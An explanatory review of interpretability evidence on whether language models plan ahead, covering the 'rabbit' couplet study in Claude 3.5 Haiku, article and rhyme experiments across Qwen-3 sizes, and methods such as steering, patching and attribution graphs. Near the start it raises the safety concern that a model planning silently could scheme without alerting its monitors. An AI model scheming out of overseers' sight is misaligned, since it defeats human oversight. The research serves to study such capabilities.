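# Planning and Backward Reasoning from Goals inside Large Language Models: The Interpretability Evidence

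## What would count as planning inside a language model

Latent planning is planning that a large language model does in its internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce an output, without writing the plan down. These models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, adding each token to the text and reading the result before producing the next. This process doesn't require a model to choose later words in advance, but some models appear to form a representation of a word or an answer several tokens before it is due, and this representation appears to affect which tokens they produce in between.

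The evidence comes from interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what networks compute internally. Researchers study planning partly for safety reasons. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model that can plan silently could scheme without alerting the people or programs that monitor it. Much of the argument depends on what counts as planning, which in turn depends on how these networks work.

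### From a prompt to the next token

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers, or tens of thousands in large models. A stack of layers then processes the vector in order, each one reading from it, computing something and adding the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, in which whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless some layer deletes it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. One run of this process is called a forward pass.

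The layers contain two kinds of component. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, process information within a single token position. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, a head adds to position $i$ the quantity

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, $W_V$ picks out what the head reads, and $W_O$ determines how it writes the result. The sum runs only over $j \le i$, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions.

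The vectors at earlier positions remain available to later ones, which matters for planning. When a model is producing the eighth word of a line of verse, its attention heads can still read what its layers computed at the line break before the first word. A representation of the line's last word could therefore sit at that line break and influence every word in between. Elhage and colleagues preferred the term "residual stream" to the older "embedding" partly because they believed part of the vector at a token is often reserved for information about other tokens.

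### Why next-token training can prepare for later tokens

It is less obvious why training would produce such a representation. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicted each next token. This seems to reward only a focus on the next token.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, explain why the inference fails. The loss on a passage is the sum of the losses $\ell_j$ at all its positions, and the prediction at position $j$ draws on what the model computed at earlier positions. Write $\theta_i$ for the weights as the model uses them at position $i$. The training signal is then

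$$\sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j > i$ reward a computation at position $i$ for helping the prediction at position $j$, even if it doesn't help the prediction at $i$. Wu and colleagues call the result pre-caching. Their alternative explanation, which they call "breadcrumbs", is that the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful at later positions, without training having favoured preparation.

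To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, they trained short-sighted models with the $j > i$ terms removed, which makes pre-caching impossible to learn. In an artificial task, the correct output sometimes depended on a sum of sines of the ten preceding inputs. When the sum mattered one time in ten, an ordinary two-layer transformer reached a normalised error of 0.016, against 0.97 for the short-sighted version and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. Probes showed that the ordinary model computed each sine as its input arrived, before the sine was needed. The evidence for pre-caching was weaker in natural language. Small models of the GPT-2 class lost little from short-sighted training, which favours breadcrumbs, but at 2.8 billion parameters the contribution of pre-caching was no longer negligible.

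So next-token training can teach a model to prepare for later tokens. But preparing a useful intermediate quantity is very different from aiming at a particular word. When an earlier activation contains information about a later word, breadcrumbs are still a possible explanation, meaning that the model may have computed the information for its immediate prediction and it also happens to be useful later.

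### Backward chaining in classical AI

AI researchers had a precise notion of reasoning from a goal, called backward chaining, long before language models existed. The planner starts with the goal, works out what would have to be true just before it, makes that the new goal, and repeats until it reaches something already true. The textbook section *Regression Planning* gives the example of a delivery robot. The robot is standing empty-handed in a coffee shop, and Sam, in a nearby office, wants coffee. The goal is that Sam no longer wants coffee.

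1. Only delivering coffee achieves the goal, and delivery requires the robot to be in the office with coffee. That becomes the new goal.
2. The robot can get into that situation by moving to the office from the shop with coffee in hand. (Picking up coffee cannot be the last step here, since that happens in the shop.) The new goal is to be in the shop with coffee.
3. Picking up coffee achieves this, and requires the robot to be in the shop without coffee. It already is, so the search stops.

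The chain read in reverse is a plan to pick up, carry and then deliver. Formally, if $g$ is the current goal and $a$ is an action that achieves part of it, the next subgoal is $\text{pre}(a) \cup (g \setminus \text{eff}(a))$, which consists of the action's preconditions and any part of the goal that the action does not achieve.

Forward search instead starts from the present state and tries the actions available there, then the actions available after those, until one branch reaches the goal. The robot might consider going to the lab as readily as picking up the coffee. The standard drawback, according to Nau's *Lecture slides for Automated Planning*, is that a simple forward search can waste time on irrelevant actions when many are possible at each step. Backward search considers only actions that contribute to the goal, but it may pursue an unachievable subgoal.

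### Forward planning, backward planning and improvisation

Nobody expects to find the robot's list of subgoals written out in a transformer's activations. The definitions in use for language models ask for less. Hanna and Ameisen give two conditions. Take a model that has read an input of $n$ tokens. It engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of some token or concept $t$ that

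- causes the model to output $t$ at some position $n + k$, where $k > 1$ (forward planning); and
- causes the model to output a context that licenses $t$, that is, preceding words into which $t$ fits (backward planning).

The requirement $k > 1$ excludes the trivial case in which $t$ is the next token. The word "causes" also excludes cases in which a researcher can predict a model's later tokens from its present activations but those activations don't cause the model to plan for them. Several earlier studies had counted such predictability as planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on would pass that test, although the task needs no planning.

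Their test case for the second condition is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". When a model reads "Texas", it may already form a representation of "Austin". If a researcher deletes that representation and the model then fails to output "Austin" two tokens later, that establishes forward planning. Backward planning also requires that the representation helped produce "is", the word in between. It very probably did not, because "is" naturally follows "The capital of Texas" even for a reader who doesn't know the capital, so the example does not count as backward planning.

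A sentence that begins "Someone who handles financial records is" will likely continue with "an accountant". Here the intermediate word does depend on the later one, because English uses "an" before a vowel sound. If a representation of "accountant" makes the model produce "an" instead of the more common "a", both conditions hold. This would be about the smallest possible plan, since the later word affects only the word before it.

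The alternative to planning is improvisation, in which the model chooses each token from the preceding text without representing a target further ahead. An improvising model can still end a line on a rhyme. It writes a sensible line and, when it reaches the last word, picks one that fits both the required sound and the meaning so far. The finished couplet may be identical to a planned one, so the output alone can't show whether the model planned it.

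Some cases fall between full planning and improvisation. A model might choose a rhyme early and use it at the end without letting it influence anything in between, which is forward planning without backward planning. Researchers classify such cases differently. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines backward planning as using the early representation to generate the intermediate tokens, and counts it as successful only if those tokens make the goal word more likely. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test. Suppressing the early representation must change the next token, change at least one more token on the way to the goal word, and remove the goal word from the output. A model whose early representation controlled only the final word would fail this test but would still be forward planning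 by Hanna and Ameisen's definition. Two groups can therefore reach different conclusions about similar behaviour without either having made a mistake.

Even the strictest of these definitions of backward planning requires less than backward chaining. A goal word only has to shape earlier words, whereas in backward chaining the model derives a subgoal from the goal, then another from that subgoal, and so on back to the present, as the robot does. For example, "accountant" can favour "an" through one learned association. Evidence of backward planning is therefore not evidence of chaining, which has to be tested separately. Researchers have looked for chaining in a small transformer trained on a single task.

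### Four ways of looking inside

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's activations. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) recorded the residual stream while models completed a thousand couplets, then trained probes on the vector at the line break to predict the last word of the second line. As a control, they ran the same kind of probe on ordinary text. The control probes predicted words eight tokens ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies, so activations do not in general allow a probe to predict distant words. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but it does not show that the model uses it, as the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes. In the couplet case, attention heads might simply have copied the sound of the first line's last word to the line break, without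 any later computation using the copy.

In a steering experiment, the researcher adds a direction to the model's activations, or suppresses one, and watches how the output changes. Maar and colleagues take the mean activation over lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtract the mean over lines that rhyme with "sick". They multiply the difference by 1.5 and add it to the residual stream at one layer and one token. If the model then ends the next line on a "pain" rhyme, something at that position can control a word several tokens away, which no probe could establish. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, stresses that steering just before the rhyme word is due may only bias the choice of that word, and that an improvising model would respond to it as well. Only an effect from further upstream counts in favour of a plan. Steering too strongly is also a concern, because it can move a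 network into states it would never reach by itself.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding one from another. For example, a researcher might run the model on one couplet whose first line ends in "fright" and another whose first line ends in "day", copy the vector at the line break from the second run into the first, and see which rhyme comes out. Ma and Rui call a position and layer a "causally active planning site" if such a swap substantially redirects the output to the other rhyme. Unlike an artificial steering direction, the patched activation is one the model actually produced, though for a different prompt. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying an activation from the normal run into an altered one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying one from the altered run into the normal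 one tests whether the behaviour needs it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that sufficiency shows neither necessity nor uniqueness, because other pathways may be equally capable of producing the behaviour, yet researchers often report a successful patch as the discovery of *the* mechanism. Patching only a subspace of the vector can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates that one direction in a subspace can track a concept while another, unrelated direction changes the output, so the patch works even though the model does not normally use that subspace for the concept.

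Attribution graphs aim at the whole route from prompt to output. They depend on transcoders, because the neurons of an MLP are hard to read directly: a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that takes the same input $\mathbf{h}$ as an MLP and learns to reproduce its output by way of a much longer list of features,

$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{enc}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}' = W_{dec}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

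Training keeps almost all entries of $\mathbf{z}$ at zero on any given input. The few nonzero entries often correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or "a number ending in 5". In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, substitute these features for the MLPs to obtain a "replacement model". For one particular prompt, they then freeze the attention patterns, add correction terms for the transcoder's errors, and calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the output. The graph of those contributions can have millions of connections. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. The pruned graph is a hypothesis about the original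 model, since the replacement may reach the same output by different means. Without the corrections, the best replacement for an 18-layer test model agreed with it on the next token only half the time. Researchers therefore check a graph by steering the features in it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and report that it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what a head carried from one token to another but not why it attended there. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later devised a way to add that information. Several groups have built open-source versions of the method, which Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen survey.

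### What "modular" means

Researchers also ask whether a model's planning mechanism is modular, which involves three properties. Its parts are separable if a researcher can alter one and the others still work, reusable if the same part is used in different tasks, and individually replaceable if a researcher can swap one for another of the same kind and the rest of the mechanism keeps working with the substitute.

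Lindsey and colleagues offer an example of each, all from ordinary reasoning rather than planning. They demonstrated separability by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They could edit the operation (opposite or synonym), the word operated on and the output language one at a time. Changing "opposite" to "synonym" with features taken from an English prompt produced a suitable synonym in all three languages, although the researchers had to apply the new features at about six times their natural strength. Their example of reuse is a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It was active in plain sums, in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations, where the model was in effect adding a journal's volume number to a founding date to predict the year of publication. The clearest example of replacement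 is a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model used features for Texas to answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed those features and activated features for California, it answered "Sacramento", so the part of the model that goes from a state to its capital also worked with the new state.

A mechanism can have some of these three properties without the others. For example, a planning mechanism might work with a new target word but only for rhymes, while a different mechanism handles the choice between "a" and "an".

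### Three views

Lindsey and colleagues think models can plan backward from goals. Their main evidence is a rhyming couplet in which Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to have selected the last word before it began the second line. Hanna and Ameisen think planning is patchy and grows with model size, so a model may plan in one kind of task but not in another. Nainani and colleagues found that, at least in a small model, much of what looks like planning is improvisation, and Jacopin's later tests on other small models are consistent with this.

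## The case that models pick a goal word and write towards it

The best-known evidence that models plan backward from goals comes from a rhyming couplet. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Choosing the most likely token at each step, the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They argue that the model had already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending before it produced "His", and that this representation influenced the words in between so that the line could end with "rabbit".

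They conclude more broadly from the example that the model does more than predict its own later output, because it holds several possible endings at once and nudging it towards one of them changes what it writes. They also describe it as working backwards from a longer-term goal and mention "backward chaining" as a name for this, although the couplet has no chain of subgoals like the delivery robot's.

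### Why the researchers expected improvisation

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the work for general readers, reports that the researchers set out to show that Claude did not plan ahead. The last word of the second line had to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense, and they guessed that Claude improvised it. They expected a graph with two parallel paths, one carrying the rhyme sound and the other the meaning of the line so far. The paths would meet just before the last word, and the model would choose "rabbit" because both paths supported it.

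Some readers found this expectation odd because language models had rhymed well for years. In the comments on the copy of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* on LessWrong, an online forum, one of the researchers replied that they had never doubted that models plan in general. They had several hypotheses about poetry, and planning was not obviously the best until they saw the evidence.

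The initial guess matters because attribution graphs need a lot of human interpretation. Researchers decide what each feature represents and which features to group together, so a team that hopes to find a plan may choose labels and groupings that suggest one. Lindsey and colleagues expected not to find one. They also settled their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of any intervention, which left less room to fit the interpretation to the results.

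### The route from "grab it" to "rabbit"

To build the graph, the researchers started at the output "rabbit" and traced its causes backwards. Many of the important ones were at the newline token between the two lines, where an improvising model would have had no need for them. In the order in which the model computes them, the main steps are these:

1. Features active at "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for rhyming with "eet", "it" or "et".
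2. The rhyme features activate features for words that could end the next line, among them "rabbit" and "habit". These candidates are active at the newline.
3. While the model is producing the second line, the "rabbit" features promote a group of comparison features, which are normally active before phrases such as "like a". The comparison features favour the word "like".
4. At the end of the line, the "rabbit" features at the newline activate "say 'rabbit'" features at the current position, and these raise the probability of the word itself.

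The third step comes from a second graph, which the researchers computed for the word "like" to see whether the candidates affected anything besides the ending. This step matters most because without it the graph would show only forward planning.

The full graph is messier and also contains features for words with an "ab" sound, which match "grab", alongside those that match "it". Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in the late layers that is typically active just before "rabbit" but lowers that token's probability and raises the probability of fragments such as "ra" and "bit". They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but they are uncertain.

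The candidates appear at a newline, and the same team often found other important information stored at newlines, full stops and other punctuation. When a user makes a harmful request, for example, features for "harmful request" tend to be active at the newlines after it. A newline might therefore be a convenient place to keep a summary of the preceding text. But a summary of the first line would not account for "rabbit" and "habit", which do not occur in the preceding text.

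### Suppressing one word and injecting another

The researchers tested these steps by changing features at the newline in Claude itself, not in the replacement model, and observing what it wrote.

When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit", its other candidate. Perrigo's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes another test, in which they suppressed the rhyme feature instead and the model ended the line with "jaguar". That word fits the line's reference to hunger but doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the rhyme feature was constraining the word's sound, not its meaning.

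Anthropic's researchers then suppressed the original candidates and activated a feature for "green", taken from a different poem where it had the same role as the "rabbit" feature here. The feature responds to the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings, so it isn't specific to rhyming. They report that the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The rhyme sound could not have led the model to this word, so whatever process carries a word from the newline to the end of the line can work with a word that the rhyme features would not have activated.

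A sceptic could object that activating a concept makes a model more likely to mention it anywhere. Perrigo recalls an earlier Anthropic experiment in which boosting a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge led Claude to bring up the bridge even when it was irrelevant. To rule out this explanation, researchers need to know whether the effect depends on where they intervene and whether the rest of the line changes to fit the new word.

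Lindsey and colleagues tested whether it matters where the model is steered. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated "green" at one token at a time, and measured how likely the model became to predict a different last word. Steering had an effect only at the newline, and not at other tokens, even ones much closer to the end of the line.

Steering changed the ending only when applied at the newline, and this is the hardest result to explain if the model improvises. If the model selected its rhyme only when the word was due, steering just before that point should have worked best. The suppression result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the newline, so there was little to suppress elsewhere. But "green" was not one of the model's own candidates at any position, and steering towards it also changed the ending only at the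 newline.

Jacopin notes, however, that the study does not report a numerical steering strength. Stronger steering might therefore have had an effect at other tokens. In his own tests on small open models, the most effective strength ranged from 1 to 25 depending on the model, the transcoder and the rhyme.

### Does the rest of the line change too?

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features to test the word "like", the model no longer led into a comparison and instead used a transition that suited "habit". This result agrees with the third step of the graph and meets Hanna and Ameisen's condition for backward planning.

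The researchers then repeated the interventions and let the model write the whole second line, drawing 500 samples in each experiment to estimate how often each ending occurred. The model wrote a different line that led naturally to the new word. This is stronger evidence than a change in the last word alone, because a model merely pushed to print "green" could have added it to the end of a line written for "rabbit".

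The broadest test used a random sample of 25 poems. The researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" at the planning position, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If every poem received both words, this is 35 lines out of 50, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 81%. Even 56% is far above the rate we would expect without the intervention, since few poems about moonlight or books would end a line on "rabbit".

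The published lines from this test are selected successes, and they vary in how much planning they seem to need. Three of the four "green" lines end in a pair of adjectives, such as "vibrant and green" for bookshelves and "helpful and green" for a chatbot. A model could add "and green" to almost anything at the last moment. Some of the "rabbit" lines are harder to explain that way. For a poem about boxes of books, the model wrote of stories that make pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit". The word "hop" comes before "rabbit", and nothing in the poem's first line suggests hopping.

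One line in the "rabbit" column ends in "hare", which suggests that the injected feature represents the animal as well as the word. The line also makes the 70% figure a little harder to interpret, because it is unclear whether it should count as ending with the planned word.

### What the attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues chose their published examples from the roughly 25% of prompts where the method worked well, and they call them a biased sample. Even a successful graph captures only a small fraction of what the model computes, and Anthropic estimates that a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words.

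The replacement model is one source of error. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active at a typical token. Ameisen and colleagues report that it reconstructs the outputs of the model's MLPs with a normalised error of 21.7%. The graph represents the missing part as "error nodes", which influence other nodes but have no causes or interpretation themselves. In one prompt, a garbled request for password-stealing software, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the model's refusal came from. The couplet graph is much more readable, but it may still omit other influences on the choice of "rabbit".

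Ameisen and colleagues also tested how closely the replacement model's workings match the original's by making the same change in both (with the replacement corrected for one prompt). One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so a claim that one feature directly activates another is safer than a claim about a long path through many layers.

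*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a more specific fault. In a small artificial network whose true computation was known, cross-layer transcoders could replace a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same answers. The usual training penalty, which keeps most features inactive, can encourage this. There is preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. In the couplet, this fault would most likely make the graph miss intermediate steps between "rabbit" and "like". It would be less likely to produce a sequence of steps where the model had none, because it replaces multi-step circuits with one-step circuits.

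A larger gap is that the graph, with its attention patterns frozen, does not explain why heads attend to particular tokens. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after the word "Aunt". Claude predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but it does not show that a head attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it. Similarly, the couplet's graph shows information about "rabbit" reaching later positions from the newline, but not why the heads attend to that position. The position test makes this question more important, because "green" had an effect only at the newline.

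Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is also weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers hold activations fixed at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that effects on features before that layer match the direct effects in the graph. They usually alter whole groups of features, and Ameisen and colleagues say they typically try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's output their most important validation.

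The couplet evidence does well by that standard. A change at the newline made Claude end the line with a different word and alter the words leading up to it. That result does not depend on the labelled features being exactly the right units, or on the graph containing every step. Choosing the most effective layer may exaggerate the size of these effects, but it does not easily explain why the new lines make sense.

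### How much one poem can support

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs, meaning concrete evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. One sound example is enough to refute the claim that a model must improvise because it writes one token at a time. It does not show how often the model plans, whether other models plan, or whether planning extends beyond rhyme.

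It is unclear how often the model plans. The researchers found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model did not plan or the transcoder had no feature for the word the model planned. These two cases look the same in a graph, so the true share could be well above half. It could also be lower, because finding a feature for a word at the newline does not establish that the model used it. Only an intervention on that poem can show whether it did.

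The full chain of evidence that Claude both chooses a goal word and writes towards it exists for only one poem, the carrot couplet. The detailed graph, the suppression of "rabbit", the position test and the analysis of "like" all concern that couplet. The test on 25 poems shows that Claude will usually write towards a word that a researcher has placed at the newline, but not that Claude had placed a word there itself. A project report on Manifund, a website where researchers seek funding, objects that Anthropic provided only a single piece of evidence from a single prompt. The objection is right about the most important experiments, but it understates the work, given the test on 25 poems.

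There is reason to expect this behaviour elsewhere. In a comment reproduced under *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, gives an example much like the "accountant" sentence, in which Claude has to anticipate "astronomer" before it can begin its answer with "An". A member of the team suggests in the same discussion that models plan like this much more generally, such as when they write Python code, where the first line of a function can state the type of value it returns before the model has written the rest.

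This argument makes planning plausible but does not demonstrate it. A model could guess a return type from the function's name and then write code to fit the type already on the page, which would be improvisation. The couplet doesn't show whether the model does this or holds a plan for the function, so that has to be tested separately. The Dallas and addition circuits in the same study show that Claude computes intermediate results internally, but neither task requires it to choose a later word and write towards it.

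Outsiders also cannot easily check the original result. Claude 3.5 Haiku and its transcoder are proprietary, and Jacopin points out that nobody outside Anthropic has verified the position test from end to end. Hanna and Ameisen describe the study as unique in providing causal evidence of planning, but Ameisen was one of its main contributors, so their assessment is not fully independent. Later work returned to the couplet in a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, and several groups have run related tests on open models, with mixed results. Jacopin estimates that some of these open models are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, so a failure to find planning in them limits how far the result generalises but does not show that it was wrong about Claude.

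## The case that planning is patchy and grows with model size

Hanna and Ameisen studied Alibaba's Qwen-3 family of open models to test whether planning depends on model size. They traced the internal workings of five models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. For a sixth model, with 32 billion parameters, they tested only behaviour. Comparing models from one family makes it more likely that a difference in planning comes from size rather than design.

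Planning grew with model size, but unevenly. The 14-billion-parameter (14B) model chose reliably between "a" and "an" by anticipating the noun. Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to plan a whole line when writing couplets, but the 14B model usually settled on the rhyme early and then did little to prepare for it.

### The accountant and the article

The main test uses the accountant sentence, "Someone who handles financial records is", and others like it. Hanna and Ameisen assembled 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 need "a" and 105 need "an". They placed a completed example before each one, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", because otherwise the models often continued with something other than an article.

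They scored each model by its recall, which is how often the model predicted a given word when that word was called for. Every model had a recall above 0.8 for "a". The models differed on "an", and on "is" in a similar test described below.

| Model size | Recall of "an" | Recall of "is" | Features for the coming noun, in "an" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | none: always "a" | fails | very few active |
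| 4B | intermediate | just below chance | many when the model is right, fewer when it is wrong |
| 8B | intermediate, higher than 4B | perfect | many when the model is right, fewer when it is wrong |
| 14B | above 0.8 | perfect | many in both cases |

The attribution graph for the accountant sentence shows how the 14B model predicts "an". At the word "is", features for "accountant" and accounting are already active, although nothing in the prompt names the profession. They activate features that promote the word "accountant", and these activate "say 'an'" features, which raise the probability of the article. As in Claude, the features for the planned word seem simply to represent that word, and they are also active in contexts without planning.

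To test this route on the whole dataset, the researchers identified planning features automatically. They counted a feature if it was active at "is" and either it promoted the planned word (or its first letters) or that word appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. When they set these features to zero in cases where a model had chosen the right article, the probability of "an" fell. Multiplying the features by five where a model had chosen wrongly raised that probability sharply, and somewhat more in the larger models.

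Any large enough change to a network can alter its output, so they repeated both tests on the same number of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing random features occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them by five never helped, so the improvement from boosting the planning features is hard to attribute to chance.

Neither change had much effect on sentences that call for "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default. It is the more common article in English and in the dataset, so a model with no information about the coming noun will usually be right to output "a", and a model that loses its representation of "therapist" will output "a" anyway. To output "an", the model has to override the default, which requires information about the noun. Both kinds of sentence had about as many features for the coming noun, but those features accounted for more of the influence on the output when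 the model got "an" right. By Hanna and Ameisen's definition, then, the evidence for backward planning covers the 105 "an" sentences. In the other 353, a model may well represent the noun in advance, but that representation does not produce the article.

### Could the effect be a coincidence of directions?

A feature adds a direction to the residual stream, and the model scores each possible next token by comparing the final vector with a direction for that token. If the direction added by the "accountant" feature happens to lie close to the direction for "an", the feature would raise the score of "an" without any later layer computing which article goes with the noun. The model would otherwise need only a general mechanism that raises the scores of both "a" and "an" when an article is due.

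Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features as before while freezing every other feature at its original value, leaving only the direct route to the output. Zeroing the planning features now did much less harm, and multiplying them by five hurt the models as often as it helped. Most of the effect must therefore pass through later features, such as those for "say 'an'". They also boosted the planning features in the middle of unrelated children's stories. The models often produced the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it, which is also hard to explain if the noun's features promote an article directly.

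Another objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word spread over several tokens, and finishing a word it has already started would take little planning. The researchers respond with their second task, which uses words that the model is unlikely to treat as a single unit.

### Verbs, Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

The second task has 360 small subtraction problems about animals. If there were two cats and one went away, the model has to continue "Now, there" with "is" because the answer is 1. For any larger answer, it has to use "are", which is the default here. The results largely match those for the articles. Zeroing or boosting the features for the answer changed only the "is" cases. A model seems unlikely to store "is 1" as a single word.

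In this task, the small models could do the arithmetic, but it did not influence their choice of verb. Every model gave the correct number when the researchers supplied the correct verb. After a wrong verb, the small models still gave the correct number nearly every time, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog", while the 14B and 32B models made many more errors. Given "is" when several animals remained, these larger models tended to answer 1, so in them the verb and the number constrain each other.

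Results were much weaker on the Spanish version of the task, where the model must choose "el" or "la" before a noun. For example, a description of a sea animal with eight tentacles should continue with "el pulpo" (the octopus). Recall of the rarer "la" rose with model size but never passed 0.6, and changing the planning features had little effect, mainly because so few were active. The features that the researchers did find responded to the English word, and English nouns have no grammatical gender. The researchers suspect that Qwen-3 isn't capable enough in languages other than English and Chinese.

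In Chinese, a number needs a measure word before the noun, much like "loaves" in "three *loaves* of bread", and the noun determines which one. In ten sentences, the researchers replaced the features for one planned noun with those for another. The models switched to the new noun's measure word in 20% to 52.2% of cases, and larger models generally switched more often. About half of this effect remained when the researchers allowed only the direct route. They suggest that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that the noun's features promote them without further steps. Ten sentences are too few to support broad conclusions about Chinese, but the results suggest that the article result is not peculiar to English.

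The middle-sized models seem to have most of the mechanism already. Boosting the planning features made the 4B and 8B models choose "an" more often, so the connection from noun to article must exist in them. They often lack the first step, which is to activate features for the coming noun. Far fewer of these features were active when the models got "an" wrong. Hanna and Ameisen call these circuits "nascent". That description rests partly on the transcoders, which can miss features, but the recall figures don't depend on transcoders and show the same trend.

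### The rhyming circuit

Choosing an article only requires looking one word ahead. To look for longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen had the 32B model write 985 opening lines for couplets on 43 topics, so that they could avoid famous poems a model might have memorised. Each model then wrote a second line. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time if both the vowel and the final consonants had to match, and about 80% if only the vowel had to match.

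They then traced the causes of the rhyming word in up to 100 successful couplets per model. One begins "Fury burns where calm once stayed", and the 14B model continued it with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". In the larger models, the process runs as follows:

1. The model starts the second line with little sign of a plan for its ending.
2. Partway through, features for being near the end of a line of verse become active.
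3. These make certain attention heads look back to the end of the first line, where "end of line" features mark the place to read from.
4. The heads copy the rhyme sound, here "-ayed", into the second line.
5. The sound features stay active until they bring about a rhyming word, and "end of line" features then end the line.

Interventions supported the role of each part. When the researchers boosted the "near end of line" features early in the second line, most models rhymed more than two tokens too soon, and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed those features, all but the smallest model rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had always rhymed before. Suppressing the "end of line" features at the end of the first line had a similar effect. Redirecting just five attention heads away from that position also reduced rhyming, but by less.

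In Claude, the features active before the second line represented specific words such as "rabbit". Qwen-3 mostly encodes a rhyme sound at the end of the first line and retrieves it near the end of the second.

### A rhyme fixed early but not prepared for

The sound features could still serve as a plan if they shaped the second line. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line by −3 and, at the same position, added another couplet's rhyme features at seven times their usual strength. The 8B and 14B models then ended the second line on the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which the researchers compare with the 14B model's normal rhyming rate of about 60%. The comparison is a little generous, since they intervened only on couplets that the model had already rhymed. But their rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, which probably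 weakened the steering. Either way, 40% is enough to show forward planning, because the features at the end of the first line affect a word many tokens later.

Steering also changed the middle of the line. In the 8B and 14B models, the steered line departed from the original sooner than a line drawn at random from the model's own alternatives did. To check whether the steered line led up to the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, and had the model fill it in while they continued to steer towards that rhyme. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after that line than after the original. It succeeded about equally often with either line, and the success rate was only about 40%, which left plenty of room for improvement. When the researchers stopped steering, the model completed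 the steered lines with the old rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

They conclude that Qwen-3 models plan forward in couplets but not backward, or at least not strongly. Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a test that also removed the first line. It may matter whether a model plans a specific word or only a sound. A model planning to end on "rabbit" can lead up to it by mentioning hunger or hopping, but the sound "-ayed" leaves the line's topic open and so gives less guidance for the earlier words.

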